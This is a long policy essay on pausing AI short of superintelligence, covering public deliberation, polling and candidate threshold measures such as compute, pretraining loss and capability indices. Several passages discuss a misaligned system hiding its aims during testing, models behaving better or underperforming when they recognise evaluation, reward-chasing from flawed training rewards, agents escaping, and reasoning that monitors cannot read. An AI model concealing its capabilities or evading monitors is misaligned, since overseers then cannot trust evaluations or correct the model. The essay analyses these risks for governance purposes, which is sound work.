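In his 50% scenario, the final year of the pause reduces the risk from about 35% to 26%. Leaving ordinary deaths aside, waiting that year is worthwhile only if the system has less than about a 12% chance of causing the same catastrophe while it is being held. If the chance is higher, launching earlier would be safer, and not building the system yet would be safer still.

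Haggstrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence could also understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities while people examine it. Researchers would then see test results improve without the system becoming any safer. A company could keep the system off the internet and stop using it to write code or design successors, but would then lose much of the help with safety research that made a late pause attractive.

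## The case for public debate now, and what the public says

Most plans for a late pause leave a company, or two governments, to choose when to stop and when to launch. Everyone else would learn of the choice afterwards. Some political theorists and campaigners want the public to debate these decisions now, before anyone has built superintelligence. Some favour a ban and others only a slower pace, but they can agree on early debate because it doesn't commit anyone to an answer.

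### Asking before the operation

Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. A surgeon needs that patient's consent before operating. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same rule to politics: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room."

AI companies already take risks on other people's behalf. Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

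A public debate can't get consent from each person affected, as a surgeon does from each patient. A majority can accept a risk for a minority that refuses it, and no procedure will get the agreement of eight billion people. The argument from consent also applies to delay. A 75-year-old with heart failure hasn't agreed to wait fifteen years for a cure, and somebody should ask her too. The argument is therefore a reason to consult people, but by itself it doesn't favour a halt or a launch.

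The case for consulting the public early is that opinions and institutions form slowly. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* cites the Reformation, which took 131 years to settle. Deliberation about AI need not take that long, but even quick forms take months. One proposed American council on AI would spend three months on briefings before its members started work, whereas MacAskill's convention would have one month to write its treaties. If AI takes over a company's research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, an assembly that wants to comment beforehand has to start soon.

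There may never be an obvious moment to begin the public debate. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, quotes an interview with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who expected AI's abilities to build up month by month. "There won't be one day when we realize 'Oh, my God,'" Schmidt said.

Meanwhile, a small number of people are deciding. Schmidt has also said that he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, published a reply arguing that companies have to choose between profit and human welfare, and that many of their chief executives acknowledge this conflict of interest.

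Much of this happens in private. President Trump met the heads of AI firms over lunch on the day he released the White House accord, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forum essay adds that when lawmakers act in public, only one side is organised. Its examples are a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down AI Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington.

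People who warn about AI can leave the public out too. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore noted that the statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as the beneficiary.

About 96% of the people exposed to an American superintelligence live outside the United States, and most of them can't vote there. So although the new Congress may well pass a law on AI in 2027, elected politicians could only partly answer the call for public debate by saying that they already represent the public.

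### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lot, let them hear evidence and question experts, and give them time to deliberate before asking for recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has for years wanted such assemblies to govern AI. She and two colleagues, including Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, made the case in Fortune (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*).

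Eleven days after Amodei's September essay, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) applied the idea to the speed of development. They think the leading companies and governments would each prefer to slow down if they trusted the others to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Embedded evaluators can do some of the verifying, but the companies engage them and write the thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' word won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

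Organisers of a national assembly typically invite thousands of people at random. They then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education. In 2021, a global assembly on climate change with 100 members adapted this method. Its organisers first chose locations at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen, and then recruited people who lived nearby.

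If 1,000 seats were allocated by lot in proportion to population, India would get about 178, China 172 and the United States 42. Americans and Chinese, whose companies build nearly all frontier AI, would together hold about a fifth of the seats. This allocation would be fair to everyone exposed to the risk, but it would give the US government an easy excuse to ignore the result. Chinese members would need to speak freely about their own government's policy, and other countries might doubt that they had done so.

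Landemore's August 2026 essay sets out how the world might get to a global assembly. She fears there may not be time for a full process, which would take years and include meetings in as many countries as possible. She therefore proposes three stages, with the slower ones correcting the faster ones if time allows.

| Stage | Who takes part | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation by AI | Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, possibly hundreds of millions of them | Months | A draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do |
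| Online deliberation | People around the world talking to one another, with AI moderators | Somewhat longer | A fuller text, which may replace parts of the draft |
| Citizens' assemblies | Members of local and national assemblies, then of one global assembly, with referendums where possible | Several years | A final text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

The result would be a "global constitution for AI", a set of principles about what the technology is for. It might not include a threshold or a speed limit. A principle such as "never build a system that nobody can switch off" might imply a halt, but somebody would still have to decide which systems it covered.

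The first stage is the only one that could finish before 2028, but it is poorly suited to the question of a halt because AI companies would be running a consultation on whether to restrain them. Their models might also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 frontier models with survey responses from 88 countries. Some models appeared more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

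Governments may not be ready to take over AI-enabled deliberation either. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) concludes that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

### What force would the verdict have?

Landemore compares her constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the constitution, but governments would invoke it and campaigners would cite it against offenders. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. She admits that many signatories violate the Declaration daily. The Declaration also took decades to gain its authority, while a halt would have to work within months.

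An assembly has more power when somebody promises in advance to act on its advice. Landemore names Ireland and France as countries that have tested citizens' assemblies. Ireland's government put abortion to a referendum after an assembly recommended reform, and in 2018 voters approved the change by about two to one. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers "Democracy Levels", milestones that outsiders can use to judge how democratic a decision about AI is.

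Landemore has also proposed, with the philosopher John Tasioulas, that a citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. An assembly with the board's power could stop a training run at once, but only at OpenAI, so the proposal has the same weakness as any pause by a single company.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. Its proposal would give citizens a hearing where governments already meet, but it would not oblige governments to act on what they hear.

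The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on assemblies chosen by lottery and argues that researchers should study enduring democratic publics instead. This worry is fair, particularly for a halt. If a government ignores an assembly's verdict two years later, the assembly will have disbanded, but unions, parties and churches can still punish the government. An assembly would probably need the support of such organisations.

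### Does the public know enough?

Most people know little about how AI works. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". Safety advocates spent about a decade trying to persuade elite institutions and now pay popular YouTube creators to discuss the danger, with one video drawing 1.6 million views. The videos raise awareness, but viewers hear only one side and nobody asks them to weigh it against another.

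*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are best at judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. Members don't usually need to diagnose a technical fault to do this. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but somebody who would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe might refuse a 10% chance, and experts disagree about which figure is closer to the truth.

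An assembly could avoid this problem by setting the highest risk it would accept and leaving scientists to judge whether a system stayed within that limit. The assembly would then provide roughly the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, and the scientists roughly the scientific consensus. Scientists still have no good way to measure the risk, but an assembly could at least say what should happen while they disagree.

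Members of a citizens' council would depend heavily on whoever briefed them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative members, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, from a pool partly supplied by AI companies. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. If a council were deciding on a halt, both supporters and opponents of a halt should check the materials.

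### Frightening people

Another fear is that the public will do something rash once it starts paying attention to AI. Katja Grace, who wants to tell the general public about the harm unchecked AI development could do, often encounters this view. She says some people picture the public as a "wild and crazy god" that might do anything once woken. She thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous.

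Her argument about regulation also supports this. She thinks too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident. If she is right, even a clumsy public reaction would be fairly safe. People who share Bostrom's concern about a badly designed pause will be less reassured. Public anger could also be misdirected. If a town blocks a data centre, the developer may build it elsewhere and train the same model.

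Two days after Amodei's September essay, Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, wrote in the title of his own piece that conceding the danger raises public anxiety instead of reducing it. He welcomed a pause but doubted that anyone could develop and enforce safeguards to keep AI under human control. People who hear a warning without a remedy may feel helpless.

Silence wouldn't stop people worrying, because they were already uneasy. In January, months before OpenAI's agents escaped, 59% of American voters in a Fox News poll said the use of AI was moving too quickly. People also can't consent to a danger hidden from them to keep them calm. The better answer to Gardels is to attach the debate to a decision, so that worried people can act on their concerns. This might not work, since people who join an assembly and see a government ignore it may end up more cynical.

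### What the polls say

The best-known poll is from the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute was about to publish its Statement calling for a prohibition, so its result needs checking against polls by organisations with less interest in the outcome.

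*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, with margins of error from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What it asked about | Main result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is growing too fast, too slowly or about right | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
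| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% slow down or stop | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% slow down or stop | Not published | Not published |
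| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

In every poll, a majority wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast, and no more than 8% wanted it to go faster. The five questions were worded differently, so this pattern is very unlikely to be an accident.

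Support for a halt is much less certain. In polls taken about a week apart, 12% told CBS that companies should stop development and 30% told Quinnipiac the same. The 18-point gap is too large to be sampling error, and the wording probably explains much of it. Quinnipiac proposed stopping only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS gave no reason for stopping and no end date. The share that wanted to keep the current pace was 37% in the CBS poll and 14% in Quinnipiac's. People seem much more willing to accept a stop that has a purpose and a condition for ending it.

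A poll for The Wall Street Journal, which Austin cites, found that 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The second figure covers two policies together, so it may include people who mainly object to a data centre near their home.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

People who distrust early debate warn that opinion will harden along party lines, after which neither side can change its mind. The polls partly support this. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to give the worried answer in January, and 22 to 27 points more likely in the three autumn polls that published a breakdown by party. Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats "seized on" his resistance to regulation as a line of attack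 before the midterm elections. The polls asked different questions, so the figures are consistent with a widening gap but don't prove it.

However, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast in both of the autumn polls that asked about it, although only 41% of Republicans told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. The camps in the wider debate also don't match the parties very well. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR (McQue, 2026), describes a range of competing groups rather than two sides. Former advisers to Trump and to Obama signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

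The parties also took up the issue without any organised public deliberation, so avoiding deliberation wouldn't have kept AI out of politics. An assembly might do better than an election campaign because its members don't need to win votes or please donors. They would still arrive with party loyalties, and those are likely to be stronger the longer politicians fight over AI, which is a reason to hold an assembly soon.

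### Opinion outside the United States

All of these polls are American, though a superintelligence would affect everyone. The best comparison between countries is a year older and covers a milder subject, the growing use of AI in daily life. The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025, and in the median country 34% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

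Pew's figures suggest that American opinion is a poor guide to world opinion, but they don't show how South Koreans would vote on a halt, because people who are relaxed about AI in daily life could still object to superintelligence. Landemore also expects opinion to differ by region, with the West emphasizing privacy and precaution, and Africa and India more interested in development and control over data. She wants any consultation to report its results by region.

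### What a poll can't show

A poll before deliberation records what people say when a stranger asks about a subject they may not have thought about for long. A politician can still conclude from these results that few Americans want AI to speed up and that supporting a slowdown is unlikely to offend most voters. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang titled *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, accepts that polls broadly indicate opinion but doubts that they can settle which rules people want or who should make them.

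None of the five questions mentioned China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down, medical treatments that a slowdown might delay, or the risk of extinction that some developers see. Someone who answered "slow down" might change their mind if told that a rival would continue, or switch to "stop" if told about the developers' fears. Polls also count mild and strong preferences the same, so they can't show whether voters would accept higher prices or slower growth in return for a halt.

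### What happens when people deliberate

Researchers use deliberative polls to estimate what people would think if they knew more about a subject. They survey a random sample, then give the participants balanced briefing papers and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Afterwards, they repeat the survey. A second sample that doesn't deliberate shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

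People's views can change a lot through discussion. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend of discussions. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79% beforehand to 40% afterwards. Immigration was a far more partisan subject than AI is now, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep opinion on AI from dividing along party lines. But the participants knew that their answers would not change any law, and it is harder to say what they would have done with real power.

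AI companies have run several large exercises of their own, which Landemore describes.

| Organiser and year | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, in small online groups | Bullying in virtual reality |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people from several countries each time | How chatbots should handle transparency, cultural differences and personal data |
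| Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model's behaviour |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How they use AI and what they hope for, in interviews with an AI |

Anthropic trained a model on the principles from its 2023 exercise and found it less biased in some areas than a model that followed the company's own principles. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. OpenAI paid ten teams to design similar methods in 2023, but Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never led to anything close to what the company's reach could support.

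These exercises show that companies can consult thousands of people quickly. They are much weaker evidence about a halt, because the companies chose the topics and asked how chatbots should behave rather than whether to build the next model. The 2025 interviews reached the most people, but all of them were Claude users, who presumably like AI more than average, and they talked to a machine instead of to each other. Landemore's figures give the size of each exercise but not how much participants' views changed.

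Researchers could run a deliberative poll on that question without a new institution. They could put Quinnipiac's four options to 500 Americans, let them spend a weekend questioning a supporter of a ban, an opponent of any pause, and Amodei, and then ask again. With a matching poll in China, or in any country that has no frontier company, each government could see how its public's answer changed when people learned what those in the other countries thought.

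## What could be measured to set the threshold

A government or an assembly that decided to stop short of superintelligence would need a way to tell how close developers were to it. Nobody can measure that directly, so every proposal uses a proxy. The four with serious support are training compute, pretraining loss, capability tests and the share of AI research that AI does. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face can also serve as triggers.

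| Measure | What it counts | When a reading is available | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in a training run | Before the run, from the developer's plan | Inspectors who can see the chips |
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting unseen text | During the first stage of training | People with access to the unfinished model |
| Capability tests | Success at set tasks | After training | Anyone, once the model is on sale |
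| AI's share of AI research | Work that AI does inside the company | After the company has used the model for some time | Staff, and any outsiders the company admits |

Companies normally want their models to look as strong as possible, but a threshold gives a company just below it an incentive to make its model look weaker than it is.

### Training compute

Inspectors can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, without seeing the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as the threshold for placing safety duties on a model's developer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures.

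A fixed compute limit restricts capability less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ *a*^*t* after *t* years. Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60, and the table uses two values near the low end.

| Years from now | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
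|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would need about three years for this run today. Three years from now, the same cluster would need six weeks at the slower rate of progress and five days at the faster one, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. At the faster rate, the run would also fall under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24.

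Legislators can keep lowering the limit. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, but a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold a year. Each cut also subjects more harmless projects to the limit.

Training compute is already becoming a less reliable way to set the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. Outside estimates had usually been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

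A developer can also move operations out of the run that the law counts, for example by using another model to write its training data. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments. Limiting the total computing power a company uses may therefore work better than limiting each run. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a cap on all the computing power a company uses to improve capabilities.

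The hardest rule to evade would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, so that companies can use their remaining chips for safety. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. With these exemptions, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, so compute would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive as a measure.

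### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Evaluators show the model text it hasn't seen before, record the probability it gave to each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

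On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to set shared limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence gained by learning to predict text. If so, loss tracks general progress even when nobody has thought to test for a new ability. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

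Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, another name for the loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested. He forecast the range from recent progress and left the industry to agree on the first limit. Developers would promise not to cross that limit until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

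The window could be very close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), two METR researchers and a colleague analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's codebase. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The latest value, for an unreleased model in November, was 0.732. The table extends both rates from that value, starting on the day Pachocki published it.

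| Yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | May 2028 | April 2029 |
| 0.156 | Early February 2027 | Late March 2027 |

Counting only released models would delay the faster dates by about ten weeks, because the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761.

The slower rate might return. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's spring model as two years of research coming together. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those years, so the steep fall could be delayed progress arriving all at once, which fits the timing well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that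 OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

### Why Anthropic objects to a limit on loss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He praises loss as a research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks for setting a limit. The most important is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His examples compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

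| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own data | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI's models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements".

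Even without reinforcement learning, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) contains a mathematical proof that choosing a model by perplexity won't always pick out the more accurate one. Suppose model A answers eight questions out of ten correctly and gives those answers a 60% chance, while model B answers seven correctly and gives them a 90% chance. If both give the right answer a 30% chance on the questions they get wrong, B's loss is 0.43 and A's is 0.65, because B is more confident in its correct answers.

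Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily game the limit. A developer could raise the measured loss by changing how it ends pretraining or by adding a second training objective, without weakening the finished model or alerting customers. Davidmanheim (2026), writing on LessWrong in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though he agrees that a developer could easily sabotage the score. Evaluators who watched the training would have a fair chance of noticing such changes, but would have to judge whether each one had an honest purpose.

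Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misalignment, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better only for that reason.

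OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. As loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and limiting one stage of training would probably increase the risk from the other.

### Comparing companies

The two companies' figures in the loss column above aren't comparable, so Claude's much lower losses don't show that it is far ahead of OpenAI's models. The companies use different test data, and Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, as Davidmanheim pointed out. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 96. If one divides the passage into 128 tokens, its loss per token is 0.75, still above Pachocki's window. If the other divides it into 160, its loss per token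 is 0.60, already below the window.

OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. For example, evaluators could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need shared test data that no company had trained on, and agreement on what kind of data to use, because a test of computer code would favour a model trained on more code.

Mowshowitz thinks the change in loss between models from the same developer matters most at first. Each company could therefore have its own limit, calibrated against what its models can do. But negotiators would then have to agree on several limits, and each company would argue for a generous one.

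### Capability tests

Capability tests measure what a finished model can do, which is closer to what people fear. But most tests become useless after a few years, because a score near the maximum can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, after which progress slowed because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

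The research group Epoch AI combines more than fifty tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so easy tests can drop out while new ones extend the scale. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The scale is arbitrary, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new data.

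A law would have to specify which version of the index to use and how to test the models. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version, more than five points higher than on Epoch's. That difference equals about ten weeks of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so its comparison may favour Claude.

Unreleased models are a more serious problem. Suppose a law had set the trigger at an AECI score of 180. No released model had reached that score by early December, but according to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model at 181.8 in September and another at 186.3 in November. Tests of released models alone would still not have detected the crossing more than two months later, while the company could already use the internal models in its research.

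Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to game than loss because, to game them, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. This argument is persuasive for models on sale but weaker for internal models, which have no customers, so outside evaluators would have to test those models themselves. They would also have to check whether a model had recognised the test and was performing below its ability.

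### AI's share of AI research

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, the most direct measure is the share of AI research done by AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each from 0, for no AI, to 5, for full automation. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a broad request and does most of the work before a person approves the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March and 26% in August, but had fully automated none of it.

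Anthropic used Claude for the ratings and compared them with ratings by its staff. Globaia reports that Claude and the staff agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude's ratings are at least as good as human ones. But a company near a limit could keep a task below full automation by having somebody approve results without reading them.

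The last few tasks to be automated speed up research the most. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. That is 1.35 times for a share of 26%, 10 times for 90% and 20 times for 95%. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and AI also helps with tasks that people still lead. But near full automation, an estimate of the share that is off by a few percentage points could miss a doubling of speed.

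Anthropic's other internal figures vary widely. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

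METR's November assessment measured the pace of progress instead of asking people about it. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on AECI before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, the near-doubling already described. The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reported that reasonable alternatives put the new pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

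But a faster pace doesn't prove that AI is causing it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger notes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same boost a year later. If so, a change in training method would have set off a trigger based on pace, even though recursive self-improvement had not begun.

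The evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment might help to settle this, but METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it would therefore not have ended the argument, but would have let other people take part. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusions about it. A rival government can't be expected to decide whether to pause based on evidence it isn't allowed to see.

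### Combining the measures

According to 机器之心, Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He would also measure how much AI speeds up research and how much people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would test internal models as well as released ones. He gives no number at which anyone would have to stop.

A law could use the measures in the order in which they become available. Developers would have to register any training run above a compute limit and admit evaluators. An imperfect limit might catch a harmless project, but the project could continue after some paperwork. If a model's loss fell below an agreed level, the model would need extra tests before reinforcement learning began. High capability scores or a large rise in the share of research done by AI would then trigger the decision on whether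 to halt.

That decision needs a rule for conflicting evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four measures detects 60% of real dangers in time, gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for a halt | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen measure gives a warning | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the four gives a warning | 97% | 34% |
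| At least two give a warning | 82% | 5% |
| All four give a warning | 13% | 0.01% |

Requiring warnings from two of the four measures does better on both counts than relying on any single measure. In the earlier example of the option to halt, waiting was worthwhile only if warning signs caught at least about 56% of dangers. A single measure would barely reach that rate, but the two-warning rule would comfortably exceed it.

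The errors wouldn't really be independent, because the company supplies most of the data for three of the measures. A company that hid an internal model could also hide that model's loss, test scores and contribution to research. Inspectors might still notice the computing power, which is a good reason to keep counting it even though it has become a poor guide to capability.

Evaluators could protect trade secrets by publishing only whether each reading was above or below its limit. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators in close cases.

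## Deciding too early, deciding too late

Even with an agreed measure, a government would have to decide how far ahead of the threshold to act. Acting on the first faint sign may halt something harmless, but by the time the reading is clear, it may be too late to halt anything. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem decades before the debate over AI training runs.

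Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. They find out by using it, and by then factories, jobs and daily habits depend on it. He called this the dilemma of control, and one of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars would be the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time doctors understood the effects of exhaust fumes, millions of people lived where they couldn't manage without a car.

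The effects of a new technology become evident only as people build it into products and use it widely, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. With superintelligence, nobody can learn that way before deciding whether to allow it. Officials have to judge from weaker systems, and those may be getting harder to understand. On 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems exchanged messages that people couldn't understand. He answered "minus 12 months", meaning they already had, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they couldn't fully follow.

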